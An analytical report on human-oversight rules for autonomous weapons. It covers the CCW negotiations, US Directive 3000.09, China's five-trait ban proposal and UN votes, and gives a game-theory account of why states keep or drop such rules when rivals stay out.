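# Human-oversight rules for AI when China or other major powers do not adopt them

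## What does a human-oversight rule require, and what counts as staying out?

A human-oversight rule is a law, treaty or policy that requires a human to make, approve or supervise a given kind of AI decision. Governments have argued hardest about such rules for decisions to use force, mainly over autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties and protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text that the rest want. Delegates draft the text in the Group of Governmental Experts. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that the parties' review conference in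 November 2026 gave the group two more years and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

Until then, each country sets its own rule. Whether such a rule can work alone depends on what it requires of the soldier using the weapon, and on what exactly the countries that haven't adopted it have declined to do.

### One drone, one vehicle

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy armoured vehicle with a small attack drone.

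With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a human approves the particular action. For example, a drone operator watches the camera feed, sees a vehicle, judges that it is her target, and orders the strike. If she does nothing, there is no attack. The drone can still fly the route, point out the vehicle, and home in once she has chosen it, all by itself. Under the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), locking on to a pre-defined target does not make a weapon autonomous. Strikes in Ukraine typically still need a human's approval, and they involve more people than a single operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts three to six people behind one first-person-view drone, including a commander who decides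 whether to engage.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. Here the operator sends the drone to an area with a description of what to attack, such as the shape and heat signature of a certain model of tank. The drone searches, finds a match and attacks unless the operator calls it off. If it has wrongly identified a vehicle, she will stop the attack only if she has a working link, enough time, and some reason to doubt the machine.

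With the human out of the loop, the same drone flies with no link back, or too fast for anyone to intervene, so the operator's last act is to launch it. She knows what kind of target it will attack, but not which vehicle it will hit or exactly when and where.

The second and third drones are both autonomous weapon systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the American policy better known as Directive 3000.09, expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. So a government that promises to keep its weapons under human supervision has not thereby promised that a human will choose the targets. Nor is supervised autonomy exotic: the ICRC finds that a human operator watches almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, and that armed forces mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships where no civilians are present. (Mines,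 which the ICRC also counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons, are the unhappy exception.)

The difference between choosing a target and describing one can be small. Under the directive, a weapon counts as only semi-autonomous if it attacks a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who picks out a column of tanks on the road and lets a drone home in on it has selected the target herself, but if she sends the drone to hunt for that model anywhere in the valley, she has activated an autonomous weapon.

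Officials do not always use the loop vocabulary this strictly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes American targeting doctrine of April 2026 that describes human-in-the-loop systems as those "in which a human initiates actions". Read loosely, that definition includes the hunting drone, because a soldier launches it. In the same report, a Pentagon official gives an assurance that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions are critical.

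### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

Many states want a treaty to require meaningful human control, meaning enough human understanding, judgment and power to intervene for a person to be responsible for an attack. The phrase has no agreed definition. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako takes it to mean that humans keep sufficient oversight, judgment and accountability over the critical functions, especially the choice of target and the attack itself.

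This standard is separate from the loop distinctions. An operator who had to approve a new target every few seconds, from a list she couldn't check, would be in the loop, but it would be odd to call her control meaningful. By contrast, a sailor may only watch while a ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles over empty sea, yet people still exercise control by deciding beforehand what the gun may fire at, where, and for how long. The ICRC's treaty proposals rely largely on limits like these, set in advance. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require supervision by a human who can intervene and switch the weapon off, but who need not approve each shot.

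The expert group's draft of July 2026 uses the phrase "human judgement and control", which combines Washington's preferred term, "judgement", with the treaty campaigners' term, "control". In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the practical measures attached to that phrase. It also regretted that the draft did not ban weapons aimed at people and no longer limited other weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

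The American wording is older and looser. Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the 2023 revision kept its central requirement that a weapon's design must allow the people who command or operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, noted that the revision, like the original, does not explain what an appropriate level is. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the 2023 text.

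The sentence does not require a human to approve each attack. It requires that a weapon be designed to *allow* people to exercise judgment, and that judgment may come early. The officials who review a new weapon check that commanders and operators can exercise it in "the envisioned planning and employment processes", so deciding where to send the drone, against what and for how long can count. The directive also defines an autonomous weapon as one that engages targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how a military service can get permission to build one. That procedure would be pointless if every attack needed human approval. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous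 Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already noted that the 2012 version neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

The Department of Defense does require senior officials to approve the weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the Vice Chairman must approve it again before the forces field it. They check, among other things, that the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it breaks off or requests further input from the operator if it cannot. They also require realistic testing and a legal review.

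The in-the-loop drone from the example does not need senior review because it is semi-autonomous. The tank-hunting drone needs review even with an operator watching, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence against attacks on bases, ships and vehicles, and only against materiel. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, law enforcement or border control.

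One argument for the vagueness is that the level of human judgment that suits a ship under missile attack would be reckless in a town, so a single fixed requirement would fit one of them badly. But the vagueness also lets the Pentagon decide alone what is appropriate, and other governments have no standard for judging whether it has fallen short. "Meaningful" is hardly more exact, but treaty parties would have to agree on what it means and could then hold one another to it.

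### What already binds every state

A country that refuses a new rule on autonomous weapons is still bound by the laws of war, and three of their principles apply directly to the drone. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

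The ICRC argues that these principles presuppose human judgment about the particular situation, although they do not mention autonomous weapons and no article requires a human to approve each strike. A bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, but it stops being one when it goes back to carrying civilians. An operator who looks at the bus before the strike has some chance of noticing the change, whereas a commander who launched a drone with a bus in its target profile had to foresee it. On the ICRC's reading, that commander must judge, when activating the weapon, every strike it might make over the whole area and period of its operation. If another available weapon would let a human intervene and so spare civilians, the duty to take precautions may require the commander to use that one.

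The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about how much of this follows from existing law. If its reading is right, existing law already prohibits many of the weapons that worry the treaty's supporters, whether or not a state joins the treaty. Governments that read the law as more permissive can field the same weapons and claim to comply.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewer has to be able to predict what the system will do, and a software change that alters how it selects targets calls for a new review. China is a party to the protocol and must conduct these reviews. The United States has not ratified it, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews.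 Each state reviews its own weapons, however, and Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, notes that China lets outsiders see very little of its process and that other major powers are not much more open. An Article 36 review therefore gives a rival little reassurance.

Military rules such as these govern what a state's forces do to an enemy, and a state that follows them accepts a disadvantage in war against an opponent it cannot take to court. Civilian human-oversight rules, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, govern firms and public bodies inside the lawmaker's own jurisdiction, where the authorities can fine an offender or keep a product off the market.

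### The ways of staying out

Non-participation, or staying outside a rule, takes several forms, and the states that keep the rule need a different response to each. A state is also a non-participant only with respect to a particular rule. The United States, for example, opposes negotiations on a binding treaty but has had a national policy on autonomous weapons since 2012.

The plainest way to stay out is to refuse openly. In November 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a resolution of the UN General Assembly's First Committee that urged states to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. Members of a future treaty would at least know that such a state's forces accept no such limit, and could plan accordingly. They would still have to decide whether to keep observing a limit themselves when the most capable armies do not. Where the forum works by consensus,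 the refusing state can also keep them from adopting the rule there.

China abstained on the same resolution. A state that abstains has not rejected anything, and its delegates can keep endorsing human control in principle while they wait for the right conditions. This makes it hard to bargain with. Other states are tempted to soften their text to win its support, without knowing whether any concession would be enough, and they may end up with a weaker rule that it still doesn't join.

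Accepting a rule under a narrow definition can do more damage than either, because on paper the state has joined. China would ban only weapons that have five traits at once, including that nobody can terminate the attack. The tank-hunting drone escapes such a ban as long as its operator can call it off, so a member that had given up drones of this type could not accuse China of a breach. A definition can also be narrow because it covers only the weapon itself. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in the CSIS study that the American definition is still applied to the drone or the missile, even though the software that directs them is taking over the choice of target. A state could then keep a strict rule for its munitions and leave the selection of targets outside it. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what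 "autonomous weapons" means, so states can do this without obvious bad faith.

A state may also sign and not comply, while the other members keep restraining themselves because they believe the restraint is mutual. Human-oversight rules are unusually vulnerable to such hidden violations. Directive 3000.09 provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and an inspector who examined such a weapon in storage would not learn which mode its crew had used.

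Finally, a state can lawfully withdraw from a treaty that allows it. The timing can hurt the remaining members, who may already have bought weapons, trained crews and written doctrine on the assumption that the rule would hold for both sides. They cannot change these as quickly as a government can give notice. A government can change a purely national policy with even less warning. The Deputy Secretary of Defense approved the 2023 directive, and a successor can replace it without asking any other country.

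## Has China refused such a rule, and who else has?

China has not refused a human-oversight rule for weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel openly have. Chinese diplomats repeatedly affirm human control and say that China will support a binding treaty when the time is right. However, the ban China proposes is so narrow that China could sign it and still field almost any autonomous weapon an army would want.

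### What China has put in writing

The core of China's position dates from 2018, when it endorsed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and proposed a narrow definition of them, with five essential features, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch listed China among 40 countries that had called for new law, with the note "on use only". A ban on use alone would leave states free to develop and stockpile the weapons. Even so, when the CCW parties failed to open treaty negotiations in December 2021, Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel.

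China sets out its position most fully in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states could ban by a treaty modelled on the CCW's blinding-laser protocol, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must stay under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war. Each country would choose its own measures for ensuring this. China opposes a broader ban, arguing that a weapon can be autonomous at some steps of an attack without striking indiscriminately, so a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence.

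In October 2025, the Chinese delegation told the UN that it supports negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). It said states should first agree on the scope of the regulation and on a working characterisation (a description of the weapons the rules would cover). A month later, in its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW parties, China praised the convention as the right forum but did not mention a binding instrument. In June 2026, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and said that all relevant weapons should remain under human control at all times, according to a summary in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN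 Informal Exchanges* (2026).

The two preconditions of 2025 can be used to check roughly how mature the conditions now are. The first was met in September 2026, when the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a characterisation by consensus. The second is harder to assess. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Brazil complained that the experts had diluted the language on prohibitions, and Norway said the limits of acceptable autonomy were still undecided. These remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record. The Chinese delegate spoke only briefly and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step.

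So China could fairly reply that states had not yet agreed on scope. But consensus on scope requires China's agreement, so China can keep its own condition from being met for as long as it likes.

### The five traits, tried on a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. An army might send one over a valley to look for mobile air-defence radars. The munition compares the signals it picks up with a stored list, selects a match and attacks by itself. An operator watches on a screen and can abort the attack by radio, so this is an autonomous weapon system with a human on the loop.

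China's 2022 paper lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

1. *Lethality*, meaning a sufficient lethal payload. The munition carries a warhead, so it has this trait.
2. *Autonomy*, meaning that human intervention and control are absent during the entire task. Here the operator watches and can call off the attack, so control is not absent. (If she never touches the button, one could say that no human intervened, but China's definition also requires that nobody had control.)
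3. *Impossibility for termination*, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. The abort link rules this out.
4. *Indiscriminate killing*, meaning that the device kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. This munition attacks only what matches its list. It may mistake a civilian transmitter for a radar and kill the people next to it, but a weapon that discriminates badly is still not one that attacks regardless of target.
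5. *Evolution*, meaning that the device learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond human expectations. The munition's software stays fixed after launch.

China's ban would not cover the munition, which has only one of the five traits a weapon must have to be banned. When Canada asked in July 2022 whether the emphasis on lethality would leave non-lethal weapons out of the ban, China insisted that the traits must be taken together. Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom recorded the exchange in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (2022), a report from the session.

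If the enemy jams the abort link, or the designers never fitted one, nobody can control or terminate the munition after launch, which gives it the second and third traits as well. The ban still wouldn't cover it, because it has a target list and fixed software. The ban would cover only a weapon that also kills whatever it meets and changes in ways its makers did not foresee. The principle of distinction already forbids such indiscriminate attacks, and it's hard to imagine a commander who would want a weapon that changes unpredictably. China would therefore give up almost nothing by accepting its own ban.

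China's paper describes its list as "not limited to" the five traits, so more could be added. If a weapon must have every trait on the list to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban rather than widen it. China also wants the definition to cover platforms with a lethal payload. This leaves out the software that picks their targets, the same gap that CSIS found in the American definition.

The version without a link also falls between the two classes. It lacks two of the traits that would make it unacceptable, but it isn't acceptable because no human can suspend it. China does not say what should happen to such a weapon. If China agreed that everything outside the acceptable class is off limits, its proposal would require a human on the loop for every autonomous weapon, which is stricter than the American Directive 3000.09. Nothing in the paper commits China to this reading, and the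 freedom it gives each country to set its own measures suggests otherwise.

Seven European states, including France and Germany, also proposed a narrow ban at the same 2022 session. It would outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". That ban would not cover the supervised munition either. It might not even cover the one without a link, because an officer launches it and is accountable for doing so. The more important difference is that the Europeans wanted states to commit jointly to regulating the weapons that remain legal and ensuring appropriate human control over them, whereas China would leave the measures to each government.

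### Two votes at the United Nations

Every UN member has a vote in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. On 6 November 2025, 156 states voted for the resolution, the United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, described the text as modest and was disappointed that it did not call for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. Russia's delegate had also announced a vote against the committee's 2023 resolution on the same subject, according to a UN record of that year's session.

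China abstained on 29 October 2026 when countries voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The count was 163 in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions, according to the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted no, and Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the others that abstained. The resolution went further than the 2025 text, yet received seven more votes in favour.

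Press reports attribute the October vote to the full General Assembly, but the date falls in the weeks when the First Committee votes. The plenary then takes up the committee's texts, and a nuclear text from the same session is expected there in early December 2026, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*. No outlet appears to have reported a plenary vote on autonomous weapons, so the October count is the latest available. Neither resolution is binding, whichever body adopts it.

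China thus abstained on a call for the kind of negotiations it says it supports in principle. One innocent explanation is that it prefers the CCW. A treaty from that forum would have the consent of all the major military powers among the parties, and China can reasonably say that a treaty without them is worth less. But China can also block any text in the CCW, whereas the General Assembly, where campaigners now want to take the issue, decides by majority. China's abstention is therefore consistent with wanting a good treaty or with wanting to keep its veto.

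China looks less like the main opponent in votes on related subjects. In its 2025 session the Assembly also passed a resolution convening informal talks on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States had voted for the equivalent text a year earlier. When it changed sides, it warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

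Another resolution from that session demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with the United States, Russia, Israel, Britain and France among those against. China did not vote against it. The British and French votes don't show that either country would let a machine launch a nuclear missile, because the text also presented human control as a stopgap until the total elimination of nuclear weapons, a goal to which nuclear powers may object for other reasons. Still, states that vote against a human-oversight rule don't always have a reputation for opposing such rules.

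### The summit declaration of February 2026

Governments have also tried voluntary declarations at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third took place in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its declaration, *Pathways to Action*, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not, writes Kyle Hiebert of the Canadian think tank CIGI in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

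China endorsed the declaration of the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023, but not the one from Seoul in 2024. The United States was among more than 60 countries that signed in Seoul. By 2026, neither country was endorsing these declarations.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays a commentator's view that both governments refused for two reasons. Each fears that its adversary would sign and cheat, since nobody can easily verify what a secret military system does. Both also regard the declaration's general principles as too vague to address concrete risks and as lacking practical force. The fear of cheating is plausible, although a state that signs a voluntary text can stop observing it as soon as it suspects a rival of cheating. The complaint about vagueness fits China's record poorly, because China accepted the first declaration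 and declined the third, which was meant to put the ideas of the earlier summits into practice.

A refusal to sign is weaker evidence of opposition than a vote against a treaty mandate, because a government may think the document useless. Still, China and the United States each declined even a commitment that no court or inspector could have enforced.

### Where nine governments stand

Some countries that oppose a binding rule do not object to human control. Russia told the September meeting that it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, but the same statement called human control an important element of compliance with the laws of war. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. A Russian diplomat was blunter in 2023. Hiebert recalls him telling a UN debate that many delegations gave priority to human control and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat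 different".

The United States praised the experts' text on human judgment and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. In early October it proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. The United States and Russia both reject a binding treaty. The United States is prepared to write common guidance, but under Russia's stated position such guidance would add little.

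India did not vote no, but its position is closer to the opponents' than that suggests. In September it asked for a mandate to continue deliberations, warned against stigmatising new technologies and opposed any parallel set of rules outside the CCW. Britain argued in 2022 that existing law was suitable for the new weapons and proposed a manual of good practice. In September 2026 it wanted a new mandate with broad support and did not mention a binding treaty.

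Reports conflict on France and Germany's positions. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying the Guardian, listed both among the countries that opposed binding law in November 2026 and argued for a non-binding agreement. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, relaying the American broadcaster NPR, listed both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules.

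Neither report seems quite right about France, which appears to accept some binding rules without insisting that all of them be binding. Its delegate said in September that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that France would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. On 22 October it joined 50 countries in calling human control over the use of force urgent. During the November conference it sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Reporters could have counted France as a supporter or an opponent of a treaty depending on which half of that proposal they heard it argue for.

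Germany's position is less clear. In September its delegate spoke of deepening work on a "meaningful instrument" and regretted the loss of some elements from the experts' text, but did not say whether the instrument should be legally binding. That statement is consistent with both reports. Outright opposition to a treaty would be somewhat surprising, since the 2022 joint paper included a commitment to outlaw weapons outside human control, but the government may have changed its position in the four years since.

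Ukraine did not speak at the September session on autonomous weapons. Antena 3 counts it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. If this is right, a country that depends on drones in a war for its survival is more willing to accept a treaty than the United States. But the claim is based on the Guardian's summary of a large group of states and does not specify which limits Ukraine would accept.

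In the table, "not against" means that a government was not one of the five that voted no. The press named only some of the nine abstainers, so a government marked this way may have voted in favour, abstained or been absent.

| State | Vote of 29 October 2026 | Position on new rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Binding treaty when conditions are mature; ban only weapons with all five traits | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs; China |
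| United States | Against | Non-binding instrument after a five-year process | Excélsior |
| Russia | Against | No new restrictions; each state decides how humans keep control | United Nations |
| Israel | Against | More talks in the CCW, without prejudging the nature of the outcome | United Nations |
| India | Not against | More deliberation; no stigma on new technology and no parallel rules | United Nations |
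| United Kingdom | Not against | New CCW mandate with broad support; reportedly prefers a non-binding agreement | United Nations; Antena 3 |
| France | Not against | Open to negotiating an instrument; seeks a mix of binding and non-binding provisions | United Nations; Head Topics |
| Germany | Not against | Wants a "meaningful instrument"; reports conflict on whether it should bind | United Nations; Antena 3; IBTimes UK |
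| Ukraine | Not against | Reportedly supports or would accept a protocol | Antena 3 |

### Ambiguity, cover or an opening?

The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations as saying that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Much of China's record fits that description. It supports a treaty but does not say when, and it endorsed one summit declaration but not the next two. A government in this position gets some of the credit for favouring a treaty while remaining free to build the weapons. It also avoids being isolated by voting no alongside North Korea and Belarus.

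Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, is more suspicious. He argues that the five-trait test excludes many of the weapons China is developing, and that Chinese diplomats are protecting the army's freedom to pursue its AI programmes. There is good evidence that such programmes exist. Hiebert reports that researchers at Georgetown University reviewed thousands of the Chinese army's procurement requests since 2022 and found that it was prototyping AI that can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

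These requests show what the army wants to buy, but they are weaker evidence of what China would give up in a negotiation. States often develop a weapon while they negotiate about it, partly to have something to trade. The definition is better evidence for Mako's view. Since 2022 China has kept the requirement that a weapon have all five traits, and by Mako's account it still did so in the expert sessions of 2025, although this requirement means the ban would cover almost no weapons. A government interested in a working ban would have had reason to relax it. Mako and de Roucy-Rochegonde also disagree less than it may seem, since a state that wanted to protect its weapons programmes with little diplomatic damage would choose to be ambiguous.

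The November conference gave some reason to be more hopeful about China's position. According to Antena 3, China and Iran were among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, in the same week that Trump and Xi discussed human control of weapons. CCW protocols are binding, so supporting one would go further than waiting for conditions to mature. In March, Mako had seen no reason to expect a marked change in China's stance.

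But the report gives little detail. It groups China with "European and NATO states" that were supportive or open, then lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding law. If both statements are true, "open to a protocol" must be a loose description. China also risked little by being open that week, because Russia was obstructing the talks and no protocol was about to emerge. And China could support a protocol that contained only its own five-trait ban, so other governments can learn little from its openness until it says what the protocol would forbid.

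On balance, de Roucy-Rochegonde's reading fits the evidence best. China has kept the option of joining a treaty without accepting any limit that would constrain its army in practice. It is still worth testing whether China would accept one. China's 2022 paper describes an acceptable weapon as one that humans can suspend at any time, and other governments could ask whether China would make that a binding requirement. Such a requirement would rule out the radar-hunting munition without a link, which China's proposed ban would allow. If China declined, it would have to explain why a weapon that it doesn't consider acceptable should remain legal.

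## When does one country's absence undo the rule for the others?

One country's absence undoes the rule for a second country when the second would lose more by being the only one to keep human oversight than by dropping it too. If it would lose less, it can keep its rule whatever the absent country does, though it may still lose something by doing so. A simple game-theory model of two states makes this comparison exact and also explains why inspections would persuade some absent countries to adopt the rule but have no effect on others.

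### Two states, one choice each

Suppose two hostile states have the same drones, which can attack with or without a human's approval. Each state either keeps the human or removes her, without knowing what the other has chosen. If both keep her, each gets a payoff of 0, and the other outcomes count as gains or losses from there:

- If a state removes the human and its rival does not, the state gets *g* − *c*. Here *g* is the military gain, such as faster strikes, and *c* is the state's own risk of accident and escalation.
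- If only the rival removes the human, the state gets −*l*, its loss from fighting at a disadvantage.
- If both remove her, each gets −*m*. Neither has an edge any more, and both live with the accidents.

If its rival keeps the human, a state gets 0 by keeping its own and *g* − *c* by removing it, so it should keep its own if *g* is below *c*. If its rival has removed the human, the state gets −*l* by keeping its own and −*m* by removing it, so it should keep its own if *l* is below *m*. Either condition can hold without the other, so there are four cases. In the table, *c* is 3 and *m* is 4 throughout.

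| Case | *g* | *l* | Only this state removes | Only the rival removes | Both remove | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint pays anyway | 2 | 3 | −1 | −3 | −4 | Keep |
| Assurance | 2 | 5 | −1 | −5 | −4 | Do what the rival does |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | +1 | −5 | −4 | Remove |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | +1 | −3 | −4 | Do the opposite of the rival |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The four cases are better supported. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Schelling (1973) started from a large population in which everyone faces the same either-or choice. He arrived at the same four cases when he let two equal blocs choose on everyone's behalf.

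### When restraint pays anyway

If *g* is 2 and *l* is 3, a state loses 1 by removing the human while its rival keeps one. If the rival removes the human, the state loses 3 by keeping its own and 4 by removing it. Keeping the human is better in both cases, so the state should adopt the rule even if its rival does not, and it needs no treaty, inspector or penalty to do so.

A rule requiring humans to authorize nuclear launches would plausibly hold even if one country did not adopt it. A government whose submarines would survive a first strike gains little by letting a machine fire its missiles, and an accident would be ruinous. This would change little if a rival automated its own launches.

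The size of *l* depends partly on the state's own strength. Jervis argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states that can survive being cheated don't have to act at the first ambiguous sign of danger and can wait to see what the rival does. So a government can protect its human-oversight rule by spending on air defence or on radio links that are hard to jam, because both reduce what it loses if it is the only one to keep human oversight.

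Officials may still disagree about *l*, the amount they would lose. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters expected a catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

### When each side needs to trust the other

If *l* rises to 5 and *g* stays at 2, both states now prefer mutual restraint, since 0 beats every other payoff in that row of the table. But a state that expects its rival to remove the human will remove its own, because losing 4 is better than losing 5. Mutual restraint and mutual removal are both stable, meaning that neither state can do better by changing course alone.

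Jervis illustrates this kind of game with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so he chases the rabbit only because he doubts that the others will stay.

The payoffs determine how confident a state must be that its rival will keep the human. Let *p* be the probability that the rival does. The state's expected payoff is −5(1 − *p*) if it keeps its own human and −*p* − 4(1 − *p*) if it removes her, so keeping her is better if *p* is above one half. In general, *p* must exceed (*l* − *m*) / [(*l* − *m*) + (*c* − *g*)]. If *l* were 8 instead of 5, the state would have to be more than 80% sure that its rival would keep the human.

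Verification would help here because each side would keep the rule if it could see that the other was keeping it. Inspectors would only have to show each side whether the other was complying. Schelling similarly argues that someone may want to carry a gun only if everybody else does, and that reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody can ban guns.

Promises help less, because a state that secretly plans to remove the human would give the same assurances as an honest one. It still wants its rival to keep a human, because it loses 1 if the rival does and 4 if the rival doesn't.

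### When both sides would cheat

If *g* is 4 and *l* is 5, a state that removes the human gains 1 when its rival keeps one, and loses 4 instead of 5 when its rival has also removed one. Removal is the better choice either way, so both states choose it and end up at −4, although both would have had 0 if they had each kept a human.

Verification alone does not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a state with proof that its rival has kept its human still gains 1 by removing its own. There also has to be a penalty for removal, and with these numbers a penalty of 2 would be enough. A state that removed the human alone would then get −1, and one that followed its rival would get −6 instead of the −5 it gets by holding back. It is harder to say who could impose such a penalty on a major power, since that depends on what the treaty's members can withhold from it.

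Repeated dealings can take the place of a penalty. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and each keeps human oversight until it catches the other without it, then removes its own for good. The threat is believable because a state would choose to remove oversight anyway once its rival had cheated. A state that is caught after one year of cheating gains 1 that year and loses 4 in every later year, so cheating leaves it worse off unless it values each year at less than a fifth of the year before.

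Slow detection weakens the threat. If a cheating state expects to go unnoticed for five years, the rule survives only if each state values next year at more than about 72% of this one. At ten years, the threshold is about 85%, which is a lot to ask of a government that may not be in office by then. As a partial remedy, Jervis suggests breaking a large bargain into small steps so that a betrayal at any one step gains little. For autonomous weapons, states could agree limits on one type at a time.

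It is hard to tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game from the outside. Both games produce the fear of a cheating rival, because *l* is above *m* in each, and that fear reportedly helped to keep Washington and Beijing out of the 2026 summit declaration. The games differ in whether a state would comply if it were certain that its rival was complying, and every government has a strong reason to claim that it would.

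### When one side gives way

When *g* is 4 and *l* is 3, each state wants to be the only one without a human in the decision. But if its rival removes the human first, a state does better to keep its own and lose 3 than to follow and lose 4. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

In chicken, a state can keep its national rule when its rival has none, but the state gets −3 and the rival gets +1. Worse, a government that binds itself by law to keep the human *whatever others do* shows its rival that removing the human is safe. An unconditional rule does no harm where restraint is the better choice anyway, but in chicken the state gives up its bargaining position by adopting one.

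The threat to retaliate is also weaker than in a prisoner's dilemma, because carrying it out would lower the state's own payoff by 1. But the restrained state would gain 3 if the rival returned to the rule, and the rival would lose 1, so both would be better off if the restrained state offered a concession worth between 1 and 3 in return. A treaty could offer technology or limits on another weapon that worries the rival. However, both sides might hold out for better terms, remove the human to show that they are serious, and end up with a payoff of −4 each.

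Jervis points out that making a breakdown worse for both sides can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. If *m* rises from 4 to 6 while *l* stays at 5, neither state still wants to remove human oversight when the other does. Campaigners who persuade governments that a contest between unsupervised weapons would be disastrous may therefore stop a race, but they also give some leverage to whichever government seems more willing to risk the disaster.

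### How a misjudgement starts a race

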